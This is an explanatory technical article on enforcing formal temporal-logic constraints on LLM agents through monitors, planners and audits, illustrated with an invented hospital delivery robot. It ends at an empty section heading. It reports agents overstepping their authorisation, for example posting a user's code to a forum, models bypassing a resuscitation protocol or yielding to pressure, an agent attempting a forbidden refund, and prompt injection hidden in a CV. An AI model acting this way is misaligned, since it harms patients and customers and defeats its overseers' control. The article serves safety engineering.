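# Putting LLM agents with formal safety constraints into real use: guarantees, world models, verification effort and certification

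## LLM agents, symbolic constraints and what a deployment has to show

An LLM agent is a system in which a large language model (LLM), a program that produces text by predicting the next word or word fragment, chooses actions and receives their results. The actions may be tool calls, such as querying a database or issuing a refund, or commands to a robot. Ordinary software gives the model a prompt containing the developer's instructions, a list of available actions, the user's request and a record of what has happened so far. The model replies with an action. The software carries it out, adds the result to the record and calls the model again, repeating these steps until the task ends. *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a survey of 38 studies by Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), lists healthcare, customer service and driving among the fields where such agents now work, and notes that some of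 their actions cannot be undone, such as a wrong medication recommendation, an unauthorised payment or a collision.

Developers mostly state an LLM agent's prohibitions in the prompt. They can instead write them in a formal language and have a separate program, which contains no language model, check every action against them. Such a program can give a guarantee, but only about a mathematical description of the world. A hospital or a bank needs a guarantee that holds in the real world.

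### Why a prompt does not bind

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre attributes the weakness of prompts to how language models work. Database software processes commands and stored data differently, so a programmer can ensure that nothing a visitor types into a form runs as a command. A language model predicts what comes next from a single stream of text, which can include both the developer's rule and a sentence hidden in a job applicant's CV. Training can make the model more likely to follow the developer's rule, but nothing enforces it. David C therefore advises designers to use deterministic safeguards outside the model to limit what the system can do.

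Agents also exceed their authorisation when no attacker is involved. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, built 286 tasks from documented cases in which an agent had done more than its user asked. In one, the user wants help with a compilation error and allows the agent to consult a forum; the agent posts the user's code there. Agents went beyond their authorisation in 19.2% of 6,864 runs with four models. Raising the models' reasoning effort barely changed the rate. Agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures in the task (23.5%) than under planted malicious instructions (17.6%). The tasks stated their boundaries in everyday language, which is ambiguous, so some of the 19.2% may be misunderstandings.

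The newest models do much better when the danger is plain. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) found that the flagship models of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic resisted a teammate's pressure to take an unsafe shortcut in at least 93% of tests. The remaining failures matter to a hospital. In a resuscitation task, a surgeon asks for a shock while a guide wire is still in the patient's vein. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 refused, but in 89% of their runs they then ordered the wire removed so that they could give the shock anyway, which the team's protocol also forbids. In another task, the protocol rules out a fourth attempt at inserting a breathing tube. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, allowed the attempt in 19% of runs when one teammate asked, and in 42% when fifteen more joined in. Three of the flagship models never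 gave way in a similar software task, whatever the size of the group. Wu and colleagues interpret these results to mean that the strongest models rarely yield to pressure but fail when they decide for themselves that a rule does not apply.

Putting the rules in the prompt helps. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) reports that it cut violations in risky cases from 286 of 300 to 122 of 300. The agents lacked facts they needed to apply the rules, which probably explains many of the 122 violations. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a study of real incidents, also records agents that did not follow rules that were in place before they ran.

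A second language model can serve as gatekeeper, but its earlier correct decisions can make it more likely to violate a policy later. Tian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Precedents Induce Policy Violations in On-Device LLM Agents*, had 13 open-weight models make the final decision on queues of requests, for example to delete files, some of which were under a legal hold. If the queue contained a file whose hold the legal department had lifted, correctly deleting it made the model more likely to delete a later file whose hold was still active. In the worst case, the share of runs without a violation fell from 94.5% to 47.1%; in the best, it fell by 0.3 points. The models were small and the main tasks did not state the rule explicitly, so these results are weak evidence about a frontier model that is given the rule. Still, a program that looks up each file's status gives the same answer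 regardless of what came earlier in the queue.

### A delivery robot and its vocabulary

In an invented example, a language model chooses the commands for a hospital delivery robot, a wheeled cabinet with locked drawers. A nurse asks the robot in plain words to bring a medicine to a patient. The model can order the robot to load, drive, scan a wristband, release the drawer or return. The robot must not release a medicine until it has checked the patient's identity. All numbers given for the robot throughout are illustrative.

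Before a program can enforce that rule, someone has to define its terms. A predicate is a statement about the current state that is true or false. Here `checked` means that the robot has matched this patient's wristband to the order, and `release` means that the drawer is opening. With `loaded` and `at_bedside`, the program has four predicates. A state is the list of which predicates are true and includes nothing else about the ward, so there are at most 2⁴ = 16 states. A trace is the sequence of states and actions that a run produces, and one trace here covers one delivery to one patient. The same definitions work for software agents. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) builds traces from tool calls, with predicates that test, for instance, whether the agent has called a certain tool or whether a refund exceeds a limit.

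The world model describes which states exist and what each action does to them. For the robot, it might include the rules that `scan` is possible only when `at_bedside` is true and that a successful scan makes `checked` true. Before the robot moves, a planner searches this model for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal and obeys the constraints. During the run, a monitor intercepts each action that the language model proposes and either lets it through to the motors or stops it. The enforcement layer is all the software that intercepts actions in this way.

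### Reading the rules aloud

Amir Pnueli introduced linear temporal logic (LTL) in 1977 for reasoning about computer programs. It adds a few time operators to the usual "not" (¬), "and" (∧), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→).

| Formula | Read aloud | True of a trace when | For the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| G p | always p | p holds in every state | G ¬(release ∧ moving): the drawer never opens while the robot moves |
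| F p | eventually p | p holds now or in some later state | F returned: the robot gets back to its station |
| X p | next, p | p holds in the next state | G (release → X logged): a log entry follows every release at once |
| p U q | p until q (strong) | q holds at some point, and p holds in every state before it | ¬release U checked |
| p W q | p until q, if q ever comes (weak) | p U q holds, or p holds in every state and q never comes | ¬release W checked |

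Xiao and colleagues use a version of LTL for finite traces because an agent's run ends. In this version, "always" means in every state up to and including the last.

The robot's constraint is the last entry, **¬release W checked**. The robot may not release before an identity check succeeds, and may never release if the check never succeeds. Three deliveries show how this differs from the version with strong until.

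| Delivery | ¬release W checked | ¬release U checked |
|---|---|---|
| load, drive, scan succeeds, release | satisfied | satisfied |
| load, drive, release, scan succeeds | broken | broken |
| load, drive, patient is away, return | satisfied | broken |

The third delivery is harmless. Strong until counts it as a violation because it requires the check to succeed at some point, and a robot cannot guarantee that a patient will be in bed. People easily confuse strong and weak until. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) asked students and researchers to put LTL formulas into English. Half of one student group, nine of eleven students in another and two of the 29 researchers read strong until as weak until. Published formulas also use both for similar rules. *Plug in the Safety Chip* (Yang, Raman and colleagues, 2023) proposes a monitor for LLM-driven robots, with hospital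 drug delivery among its motivating cases. It uses weak until for a rule about switching on a coffee machine before picking up a book. For a rule of the same form, about not picking up a pie before the fish is in the fridge, it uses strong until, which also requires the robot to make sure the fish gets there.

Xiao and colleagues check such a formula by translating it into a finite automaton, a device with a fixed number of internal states that reads the trace one step at a time. Three states suffice for ¬release W checked. The automaton starts in "waiting". If `checked` becomes true, it moves to "cleared" and stays there. If `release` becomes true while `checked` is false, it moves to "broken" and stays there. Before each action, the monitor computes the automaton's next state and blocks the action if that state is "broken".

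### Safety and liveness

Logicians sort such rules into two kinds. A safety property says that something bad never happens. Every violation occurs at a definite moment, and nothing later in the trace can repair it. For example, once the drawer has opened for an unchecked patient, a later scan doesn't help. A liveness property says that something good eventually happens, for example G (loaded → F (delivered ∨ returned)), "whenever the robot has loaded a medicine, it eventually delivers it or brings it back". No matter how long the robot has delayed, it could still comply. Strong until combines a safety property with a liveness property, since p U q is equivalent to (p W q) ∧ F q.

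A monitor can enforce a safety property by halting the run at the first action that would break it. It can't enforce a liveness property this way, because no single action breaks one. In Xiao and colleagues' system, a liveness requirement stays pending during the run and becomes a failure only if the run ends without the required response, by which time the monitor can only report the failure.

"Safety" here is a technical term, and satisfying a safety constraint is not the same as preventing harm. A robot that never leaves its charging station satisfies ¬release W checked, but a patient who needed the medicine at noon may be worse off for it. For this reason, Dantas and colleagues measure agents by the safe success rate, the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly without breaking a constraint, so the idle robot scores zero.

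### Four words for being sure

Engineers distinguish verification from validation. Verification checks a system against its specification. For the robot, that could be a proof that no plan the planner accepts breaks ¬release W checked. Validation checks whether the specification and the model fit the real need and the real world. Pharmacists and nurses would have to say whether this formula rules out the mistakes they worry about and whether the model resembles their ward. Verification can succeed completely even when the formula is wrong, and further proofs would not reveal the error.

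Assurance means giving other people good reason to rely on the system. It usually produces an assurance case, a structured document that supports a safety claim with arguments and evidence and that a critic can challenge point by point. Certification is an authorised assessor's decision that the system meets a named standard or law. A research prototype can stop well short of certification. Yang and colleagues, for example, describe their formulas as a possible route towards an industrial safety standard but leave meeting it outside their scope.

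### The deployment argument

Constraint systems have done well at enforcing their rules, but the conditions attached to these results matter as much as the results. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025) reports full conformance on several benchmarks, and Yang and colleagues' monitor, using formulas that experts had checked, kept every simulated household run within the rules. The monitor detects every violation in advance "assuming we have perfect truth value functions and transition model", that is, if the software always knows which predicates are true and what each action will do. In the simulated runs, Yang and colleagues took the truth values from the simulator itself. For the demonstration on a real robot, they also assumed that the experts had approved no mistranslated formula and that nothing mechanical would fail. Xiao and colleagues' notation makes such assumptions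 explicit. Every contract has an assumption about the environment, such as that a policy service supplies valid authorisations, and a guarantee that the agent must meet only while the assumption holds.

When one collects such conditions and adds what a working hospital would need, the case for switching the robot on has six premises:

1. In the model, no permitted action sequence breaks the constraints.
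2. The constraints capture what must not happen.
3. The model covers what the world does.
4. The system reads the predicates correctly.
5. The enforcement software is correct and sees every action.
6. A blocked action leaves the system in a safe state.

Therefore the remaining risk is tolerable.

Premise 1 is the only one that a proof about the model can establish by itself. Premises 3, 4 and 5 extend the result to the ward, because if the drawer, the scanner and the code behave as they do in the model, then real deliveries also satisfy ¬release W checked. Premise 2 is needed to conclude from this that nobody receives a medicine meant for someone else. Premise 6 deals with the deliveries in which the monitor steps in, which the formula does not cover.

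Each premise can fail while the other five hold. The model may include a remote override that opens the drawer without a scan, and the planner may treat it as permitted (premise 1). The constraint may require a check of the patient but not specify which drawer opens, so the right patient gets the wrong box (2). Two patients may swap beds between scan and release, an event the model does not include (3). The scanner may accept a wristband that someone left on the bedside table (4). A maintenance command may reach the lock by a route that bypasses the monitor (5). The monitor may correctly block a release, leaving the robot waiting in a doorway that an emergency team needs (6). In any of these cases the conclusion could still be true, since a nurse may notice in time, but the argument no longer supports it, even with more evidence for the other premises.

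The conclusion is only that the risk is tolerable, because premises about wards and scanners always have exceptions. Let pᵢ be the probability, per delivery, that premise i fails in a way that causes harm. If those are the only routes to harm, the total risk per delivery is at most p₁ + p₂ + … + p₆, whether or not the failures are independent. Suppose a proof brings p₁ to zero, the scanner accepts a wrong wristband with harmful results once in 10,000 deliveries, and the other four premises each fail harmfully once in a million. The sum is then 0.000104. At 200 deliveries a day, or 73,000 a year, that bounds the average number of harmful events at about 7.6 a year, nearly all from the scanner.

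## What a planner or monitor guarantees

Premise 1 of the deployment argument is that no action sequence the planner or monitor permits breaks the constraints in the world model. This premise concerns only the model, and it can be settled mathematically with a method older than language models. A program turns the constraints into an automaton, runs it alongside the agent, and refuses any action after which no continuation could satisfy the constraints.

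### From a formula to an automaton

The construction uses a rewriting step called progression, which splits a temporal formula into a demand on the present state and a demand on the rest of the trace. For weak until, the split is

p W q ≡ q ∨ (p ∧ next(p W q))

Either q holds now, or p holds now and the same formula holds from the next state onwards, if there is a next state. In the hospital rule, p is ¬release and q is `checked`. Substituting the truth values of one state leaves one of three formulas:

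- If `checked` is true, the formula reduces to "true", and the rule demands nothing more.
- If `checked` is false and `release` is true, it reduces to "false", and no later event can repair it.
- If both are false, the original formula comes back and applies to the next state.

These leftovers are the automaton's three states, "cleared", "broken" and "waiting". For a longer formula, the program keeps rewriting each new leftover until no new ones appear. In the worst case, the number of states grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, but short ordering rules like this one need only a few.

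A state is accepting if the run may end there without breaking the rule. Here "waiting" and "cleared" are accepting. People easily confuse this rule with strong until, ¬release U checked, which gives the same three states and the same arrows. The only difference is that "waiting" is not accepting under strong until, because the formula still requires a successful check.

Next, the program works backwards from the accepting states. It marks them as live, then marks every state with an arrow into a live state, and repeats until nothing changes. Any unmarked state is dead, since no continuation from it leads to acceptance. In the hospital rule, only "broken" is dead. The program does all this before the robot moves, so during the run the monitor only looks up the next state in a table.

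The liveness rule G (loaded → F (delivered ∨ returned)) needs an automaton with two states. It is in "owing" after the robot loads a medicine and until the robot delivers or returns it, and in "settled" otherwise. Only "settled" is accepting, but "owing" is live because the robot can still deliver or return the medicine.

Yang and colleagues join all their constraints with "and" and build one automaton from them, because separate automata would miss conflicts between constraints. Suppose one rule requires the robot to go to the pharmacy after any visit to the isolation ward, and a hygiene rule forbids the pharmacy after such a visit. Each rule alone allows the robot to enter the isolation ward. Together they make a violation certain once it has entered, so the joint automaton has a dead state there and the monitor stops the robot before it enters.

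Rules also have to distinguish individual people and objects. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026), a system that steers agents through company procedures, uses a weak until much like the hospital's to forbid train or flight bookings until the agent has checked the distance. It tracks each route separately, so checking Toronto–Chicago does not allow a booking for Toronto–Montreal. A robot serving 30 patients would likewise need a `checked` and a `release` for each patient. One joint automaton for 30 copies of the rule could have up to 3³⁰ states, about 200 trillion. Since these copies cannot conflict, a monitor can run 30 small automata side by side instead.

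### A permitted release and a refused one

The table tracks the release rule and the duty to deliver or return across two deliveries. For a refused action, it shows the states the action would have led to. In this model, opening the drawer at the bedside counts as delivering.

| Delivery | Proposed action | Release rule | Duty | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | load | waiting | owing | permitted |
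| A | drive | waiting | owing | permitted |
| A | scan, which succeeds | cleared | owing | permitted |
| A | release | cleared | settled | permitted |
| A | stop | cleared | settled | permitted |
| B | load | waiting | owing | permitted |
| B | drive | waiting | owing | permitted |
| B | release, without a scan | broken | settled | refused |
| B | stop | waiting | owing | refused |
| B | return | waiting | settled | permitted |
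| B | stop | waiting | settled | permitted |

In delivery B the monitor blocks the release because it would move the automaton to "broken", which is a dead state. The drawer stays shut, the automaton stays in "waiting", and the language model has to propose another action. The monitor also blocks the robot from ending the run in "owing", because that state is not accepting. The robot may still continue from "owing" because the state is live.

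Yang and colleagues' monitor, the Safety Chip, treats stopping in the same way. In one of their examples, a robot had to put a book on a shelf under ten constraints. After shelving the book, the model tried to stop, but the monitor blocked it because the constraints by then also required the robot to visit the television and deliver mail to the office table. The robot did both, and the model tried to stop again. The monitor blocked it again because the robot had passed through the hallway, and one constraint required it to visit a statue after doing so.

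### The guarantee and its two assumptions

The monitor reads which predicates are true now, looks up in the world model which predicates could be true after the proposed action, and advances the automaton for each possible outcome. It permits the action only if every resulting automaton state is live. It permits the agent to stop only when the automaton is in an accepting state.

The guarantee has two assumptions:

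- **Correct transition model.** Whatever the predicates are after an action, the model listed that outcome as possible.
- **Correct predicate values.** Before each action, the predicates that the monitor reads as true are the ones that are true.

If both hold, the automaton that follows the real trace is in a live state after every permitted action. The agent therefore never breaks a safety constraint, and if the run ends with a permitted stop, the trace satisfies all constraints, including liveness constraints.

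The proof is by induction on the number of actions. The automaton starts in a live state, since otherwise the constraints would contradict each other and the monitor would permit nothing. Suppose that after some number of actions the monitor's record of the automaton state is correct and that state is live. When the agent proposes an action, the monitor looks up the right entry in the model because the predicate values are correct. The real outcome is among those listed there because the transition model is correct. The monitor permits the action only if every listed outcome leads to a live state, so the real next state is live. The monitor then reads the new predicates correctly, so its record is also correct for the next step.

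The proof fails at a different step depending on which assumption is false. If the model lists only a change of position as the outcome of `drive`, but a jolt at a door sill springs the drawer open, the monitor permits `drive` and the real trace enters "broken". The monitor detects the open drawer at its next reading, after the violation has occurred. If the scanner instead reads a wristband lying on the bedside table, the monitor's record moves to "cleared" while the real trace is still "waiting". The monitor then permits the release, and its own records never show the error, which makes a faulty reading worse in this respect than a missing outcome in the model.

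Software agents often need less from the transition model. A rule about which calls an agent makes, such as "no refund call before an authentication call", concerns events inside the program that checks them, so once the monitor lets the refund call through, the call has happened. The robot's rule is about the drawer itself, and physics can intervene between the command and the drawer's movement. A rule about the command "open the drawer" would be easier to guarantee but would protect the patient less.

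### Which constraints a monitor can enforce

Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* characterised the policies that a mechanism can enforce by monitoring a program as it runs, and introduced automata that specify exactly those policies. According to Basin et al.'s (2012) summary of the result, such a mechanism can enforce a policy only if the policy is a safety property of traces. *VIGIL* (2026) applies the same limit to LLM agents that follow written skill instructions.

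Such a monitor can only halt the run, so it can only prevent violations that happen at a definite moment. Logicians call a trace up to and including that moment a bad prefix. The sequence load, drive, release is a bad prefix for the hospital rule. The constraint F returned, "the robot eventually returns", has no bad prefix, and halting the robot before it returns would itself violate the constraint.

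*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) calls a constraint enforceable if it has at least one bad prefix, and checks pure liveness constraints only after the run. This condition is looser than Schneider's, which requires a safety property, where every violation has a bad prefix. The strong until formula ¬release U checked is enforceable in the looser sense because load, drive, release is a bad prefix for it. But the delivery in which the patient is away and the robot goes home also violates the formula, and contains no bad prefix. A monitor that treats the formula as enforceable will block some violations and can only report the others.

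*Monitoring Constraints and Metaconstraints with Temporal Logics on Finite Traces* (2020) distinguishes four states of a constraint during a run: true, false, temporarily true and temporarily false. In "waiting", the weak version is temporarily true, since stopping now would satisfy it, and the strong version is temporarily false. A monitor has grounds to block an ordinary action only if the action would make a constraint false rather than temporarily false.

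Engineers can work around the limit on liveness in three ways, each with a drawback. The monitor can refuse to let the agent stop while a duty is open, as in delivery B. This replaces "the robot eventually returns" with "the robot never declares itself finished before it has returned", which is a safety property, but the agent may still circle the ward until its battery dies. Anand and colleagues' system also refuses the finishing call while duties are open, but only until the agent has used a preset number of calls. The designer can instead set a deadline, such as "return within 40 actions of loading". This property has a bad prefix, and a monitor that counts actions can restrict the agent to the way home while enough actions remain to get there. Finally, the designer can let the monitor issue its own commands, for example to drive the robot home. These more powerful monitors can enforce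 some properties beyond safety, but the guarantee then depends on whether the drive home succeeds.

A monitor cannot enforce every safety property. For example, the rule that the drawer must never be open while a visitor stands within a metre of it is a safety property, because every violation happens at a definite moment. The monitor can block the drawer from opening when a visitor is near, but it cannot stop a visitor from walking up to a drawer that is already open, because it can observe visitors but control only the robot. To rule out violations, it would have to block every release during which a visitor could approach, which on an open ward may be all of them.

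Anand and colleagues represent this division of control as a game on a graph, in which the agent chooses tool calls at some points and the environment chooses their results at others. Before any run, their program marks the calls that break a requirement immediately or make a later breach unavoidable, and those that bring the agent closer to fulfilling its duties. The game allows a milder test, which a call passes if some compliant way of finishing still exists, and a stricter one, which it passes only if the agent can finish compliantly whatever the environment does. If the hospital required the robot to deliver every medicine it loads, with no option to return it, loading would pass the milder test, because the patient may well be in bed, but fail the stricter one, because the patient may be away all day. Under the stricter test the robot would therefore refuse to load, which would point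 to a fault in the requirement.

### Before, during and after the run

A planner checks before the run. Its model is usually a file in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), which describes each action by its precondition and its effect. For the robot's scanner, the entry could be:

```
(:action scan
  :precondition (at_bedside)
  :effect (checked))
```

The planner searches over pairs of a world state and an automaton state. The robot has 16 possible world states and the release rule has three automaton states, so there are at most 48 pairs. Starting from the empty robot at its station, the planner tries every applicable action, drops any pair whose automaton state is dead, and continues until it reaches the goal. The shortest plan it can find is load, drive, scan, release, because leaving out the scan leads to "broken". If the planner exhausts the pairs without reaching the goal,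 it has proved that no compliant plan exists in the model. A monitor can't show this in advance because it checks one action at a time.

A planner can also guarantee liveness in the model, because it computes the plan through to its end. But this makes it depend more on the model than a monitor does. The entry above treats every scan as successful, so a plan built on it doesn't cover what to do when a smudged wristband fails to scan. A monitor rereads the predicates after each action, so it never predicts more than one step ahead.

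An audit checks the recorded trace after the run has ended, so it can decide every constraint, including liveness. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) applies this method to recorded runs from two collections of attacks on agents, AgentDojo and STAC, using MonPoly, an existing monitor for a logic that can express deadlines and refer to data. Its main lesson is that rules that depend on history can be enforced only if the logs reliably show where each piece of data came from. The robot's auditor, whatever logic it used, would likewise be unable to detect a wrong patient if the log contained "scan succeeded" but not whose wristband was scanned.

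| | Planner, before | Monitor, during | Audit, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs | the complete plan and a model of every step | the next action, its possible outcomes and the current predicates | a complete and accurate log |
| Promises, if these are right | the whole plan satisfies safety and liveness constraints | no permitted action breaks a safety constraint | it finds every violation, including duties left open |
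| Cannot promise | anything about steps that the agent adds later | that the agent will finish | prevention |

Most LLM agents choose each call after seeing the result of the last one, so there is no complete plan to check at the start. In the survey by Dantas and colleagues, 15 of 38 studies verify before execution, and most of these need a finite workflow defined in advance. Eight verify during the run and six afterwards. For an agent that plans as it goes, a monitor therefore provides the only guarantee available before harm occurs, and that guarantee covers safety constraints one action at a time. Designers can strengthen it by making the agent commit to a short plan, checking that plan in full, and replanning whenever a result differs from the prediction. In a related approach, Anand and colleagues' system analyses the whole game once for each procedure manual, and its monitor then looks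 up the answers.

### Safety Chip

In 2023, Yang and colleagues tested their monitor with GPT-4 on 20 household tasks in the VirtualHome simulator, with up to five constraints per task. A run counted as successful if it ended in the goal state and as safe if the automaton never entered an invalid state. One set of experiments constrained only the order in which the agent visited four rooms. The other, shown here, also constrained how it handled objects.

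| Agent | Completed the task | Broke a constraint |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 without the constraints | 94% | 70% |
| GPT-4 with the constraints in its prompt | 100% | 44% |
| GPT-4 with the monitor, formulas unchecked | 88% | 6% |
| GPT-4 with the monitor, formulas checked by experts | 98% | 0% |

GPT-4 with the constraints in its prompt completed every task, but its safe success rate was only 56%. With the monitor and checked formulas, the rate was 98%. The violations that remained with unchecked formulas came from mistranslated constraints. In the four-room experiments, the agent with the monitor and checked formulas again had no violations and completed 98% of tasks.

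Yang and colleagues then put the system on a four-legged Spot robot in a room with 23 objects and landmarks. They ran two tasks twice each, with up to ten constraints per task. The monitor again prevented every violation, and the robot completed 98% of its runs. With the constraints only in the prompt, the robot also completed 98%, but only 34% of runs were safe, and no run with more than five constraints was safe. In three further tests, the constraints contradicted the task. The monitored robot gave up without entering an unsafe state, while the unmonitored versions attempted the task anyway.

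The model and the prompt results are now out of date, and newer models would surely follow ten constraints better. The zero in the last row, however, follows from the guarantee above, because the same automaton both blocked actions and defined what counted as unsafe, and the simulator supplied the predicates. The experiment therefore mainly shows that the software did what the proof describes and that the robot still completed its tasks.

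### Agent-C

Automata of this kind work with a fixed list of predicates, but a shop's rules refer to order numbers, payment methods and e-mail addresses that can't all be listed in advance. Agent-C, the system in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, therefore uses an SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver, a program that decides whether a formula about numbers, text and similar data can be true for some values of its unknowns. A developer writes rules with words such as Before, After and Forall. For instance, the agent must find a customer by e-mail before it looks up an order, and that customer must own the order.

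When the language model starts to generate a tool call, Agent-C combines the rules, the calls made so far and the new call into one formula, with future calls as unknowns. If the solver finds values for them, a compliant continuation exists and the call may run. If it finds none, Agent-C discards the call. With an open-weight model, it then backs up through the generated text and samples again. It can't see a commercial model's internal probabilities, so it asks the model again instead. Agent-C allows a call only if the solver finds a solution, so a timeout also blocks the call.

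In one test, a customer asked for a PayPal refund on an order paid by credit card. Claude Sonnet 4.5 attempted the refund even though its prompt contained the policy against it. With Agent-C, a query to the shop's database showed that the payment methods differed. No continuation could make the call compliant, so the agent refused and passed the customer to a human.

Agent-C's developers prove that every call it returns keeps the trace compliant, and that every run that ends normally satisfies the rules. A run can also end with an error if the model stops while required calls are still pending, and the proof does not claim completeness for those runs. Both general assumptions apply here too. Agent-C reads the database's state through functions that the tools' developers supply, and it assumes that no other process changes that state. If a customer changes the payment method on the website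 between the check and the refund, the proof no longer applies.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* reports that, with Agent-C, average conformance on 165 ordinary customer-service tasks and 34 adversarial ones rose from 77.4% to 100% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 83.7% to 100% for GPT-5. Without Agent-C, Sonnet 4.5 conformed in 93% of ordinary retail tasks, but in only 70% of ordinary airline tasks and 24% of adversarial retail tasks. With Agent-C, the share of ordinary tasks completed within the rules also rose, from 66.1% to 69.3% for Sonnet 4.5 and from 61.0% to 64.3% for GPT-5.

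### AgentSpec and AgentLTL

*AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) offers a simpler language in which each rule has a trigger, a list of conditions and a response. One example rule runs before any bank transfer and prompts the user to confirm if the recipient is outside the family. Other responses stop the agent, carry out a prepared action or prompt the language model to examine its plan. The software intercepts the agent before each action, after each result and at the end of the task.

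AgentSpec's conditions are ordinary Python functions, which makes the language flexible but its guarantee weaker. It has no "until" operator, so for the hospital rule a developer would trigger on `release` and write a function that searches the trajectory for a successful scan. Nobody has proved anything about that function, and without an automaton the software cannot detect that a harmless-looking action leads to a dead end. A response that sends the question back to the language model gives no guarantee.

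In tests with household robots, Wang and colleagues' AgentSpec rules still stopped every hazardous task in all ten categories, such as pouring water on a laptop, while the completion of safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. In eight traffic scenarios, the rules kept a simulated car within the law every time. For a programming agent, they flagged 333 of 422 risky programs. Of the 89 they missed, 58 did not contain the flaw the agent had been asked to write; excluding those, the rules flagged 91%. Wang and colleagues wrote the rules from descriptions of the same risks, so these figures are better evidence that the language can express such rules than that a hospital would think of the right ones. On the retail tasks used for Agent-C, the smaller open model Qwen3-32B conformed in 84% of ordinary cases with AgentSpec, compared with 38% with no guard and 100% with Agent-C. Agent-C's developers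 wrote the AgentSpec rules for that comparison.

AgentLTL, from July 2026, uses one set of temporal formulas both to block calls and to score finished runs. Elkoussy and Perez tested it with seven open-weight models on twelve artificial procedures, with up to 50 tool calls per run. In the block-and-warn setting, the monitor blocks a violating call and warns the model. If the model immediately repeats the identical call, the monitor treats this as a deliberate override and lets it through, so this setting doesn't guarantee compliance. The average compliance score rose for five models, in the best case from 0.60 to 0.87, and fell slightly for two that already scored well. A stricter setting never lets a violating call through and ends the run after three violations of the same constraint. Under it, three of the seven models scored lower than with no enforcement.

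A stricter monitor can lower the compliance score because the score also counts calls that the procedure requires. A run that the monitor cuts short breaks no prohibition but leaves many of those calls unmade. The languages also define "before" differently. In Agent-C, Before only requires, for example, that if the agent looks up an order, it has identified the customer earlier. In AgentLTL, Before(scan, release) is false unless both calls occur, so the robot that finds an empty bed and goes home would fail, though it would comply under Agent-C's definition.

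### What "100%" means in a closed domain

Agent-C's 100% conformance on 199 tasks is closer to a check of a theorem than to a statistic for estimating an error rate. Conformance was 100% for every model in the study, including Qwen3-8B, an open model that conformed in only 23% of ordinary retail tasks without Agent-C. The result doesn't depend on how well the model behaves, so it will still hold when a customer or a new model behaves differently. More tasks could expose a bug in Agent-C or a badly encoded rule, but they should hardly change our confidence in the logic.

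The theorem applies because the domain is closed. The agent can act only through a fixed list of tools, and each call has a known form. A database holds all the facts that the rules mention, no other process alters it during the run, and someone has translated the policy document into formulas. "100%" means that no recorded sequence of calls broke those formulas. The formulas don't cover what the agent writes to the customer or whether some entries in the record are true. For rules that require the customer's consent, the developers added a tool that only records that the customer has agreed. The language model calls this tool, so a model that called it without asking the customer would satisfy the formula.

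Scores are lower when something other than the monitor judges success. Anand and colleagues also block calls using LTL and a solver, but they count a task as passed only if the benchmark's own evaluator passes it in all five runs. Their system raised GPT-5.4 mini's score from 62% to 77% on one set of procedures, Claude Haiku 4.5's from 23% to only 26% on a retail set, and that of the open model Qwen3 from 23% to 92% on healthcare procedures. The remaining failures do not refute the logic, because they can have other causes. One language model wrote the formulas from the manual and another turned text into predicates, and either could have introduced errors. An agent can also obey every rule and still fail the task, and a single failed run in five means the task is not counted as passed.

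## Whether the constraints say what was meant

A planner or monitor enforces whatever formulas it receives. Premise 2 of the deployment argument is that these formulas capture what must not happen, and it can fail in four ways:

- **Wrong translation.** Someone stated the right rule in English, but the formula means something else.
- **Vacuous rule.** The formula holds for a reason unrelated to its purpose, so it never blocks anything. A rule that the robot must stop when the fire alarm sounds does nothing if the predicate `alarm` can never become true.
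- **Missing rule.** Nobody thought of the harm, so there is no sentence to translate.
- **Inexpressible harm.** People know about the harm, but the logic or its list of predicates cannot describe it.

A formula can also be too strict. For example, G ¬release prevents wrong deliveries by forbidding all deliveries. This lowers the safe success rate but does not refute premise 2, which concerns harm that the formulas allow.

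### One patient or two

The rule ¬release W checked is correct for a trace that covers one delivery to one patient. Suppose the hospital sends the robot to several patients on one round and records the round as a single trace. The predicate `checked` refers to the patient beside the robot, so it is true from a successful scan until the robot drives away. The robot scans Anna's wristband, releases her medicine, drives to Ben and opens the drawer without scanning him. This trace satisfies the formula because Anna's scan moved the automaton to "cleared", where it stays for the rest of the round.

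An obvious repair is to require a new check after each release:

(¬release W checked) ∧ G (release → next(¬release W checked))

As before, "next" applies only if there is a next state. This formula blocks the earlier unchecked release to Ben, but it still allows one if Anna's scan succeeds and she then declines the medicine. Her scan has already satisfied the first half of the formula, and the second half applies only after a release, so the robot may drive to Ben and open the drawer without another scan.

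A shorter formula blocks both: **G (release → checked)**, "whenever the drawer opens, the patient beside the robot has passed the check".

| Round | Right verdict | ¬release W checked | New check after each release | G (release → checked) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| scan Anna, release, return | permit | permits | permits | permits |
| Anna is away, return | permit | permits | permits | permits |
| scan Anna, release, drive to Ben, scan Ben, release | permit | permits | permits | permits |
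| scan Anna, release, drive to Ben, release | block | permits | blocks | blocks |
| scan Anna, who declines, drive to Ben, release | block | permits | permits | blocks |

The repair works only if something resets `checked`. If `checked` stayed true after the first successful scan, G (release → checked) would forbid only the releases before that scan, and so be equivalent to the formula it replaces. The planner's `drive` action therefore needs the extra effect `(not (checked))`, and the monitor's software must also clear the predicate on each `drive`.

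Another round shows that the repaired formula still has a gap. If the robot carries Anna's and Ben's medicines in separate drawers and `release` means that any drawer opens, the formula lets the robot scan Anna and open Ben's drawer. The hospital can instead write one rule per drawer, G (open_d → match_d), where `match_d` means that drawer d holds the order of the patient beside the robot.

### How well language models translate

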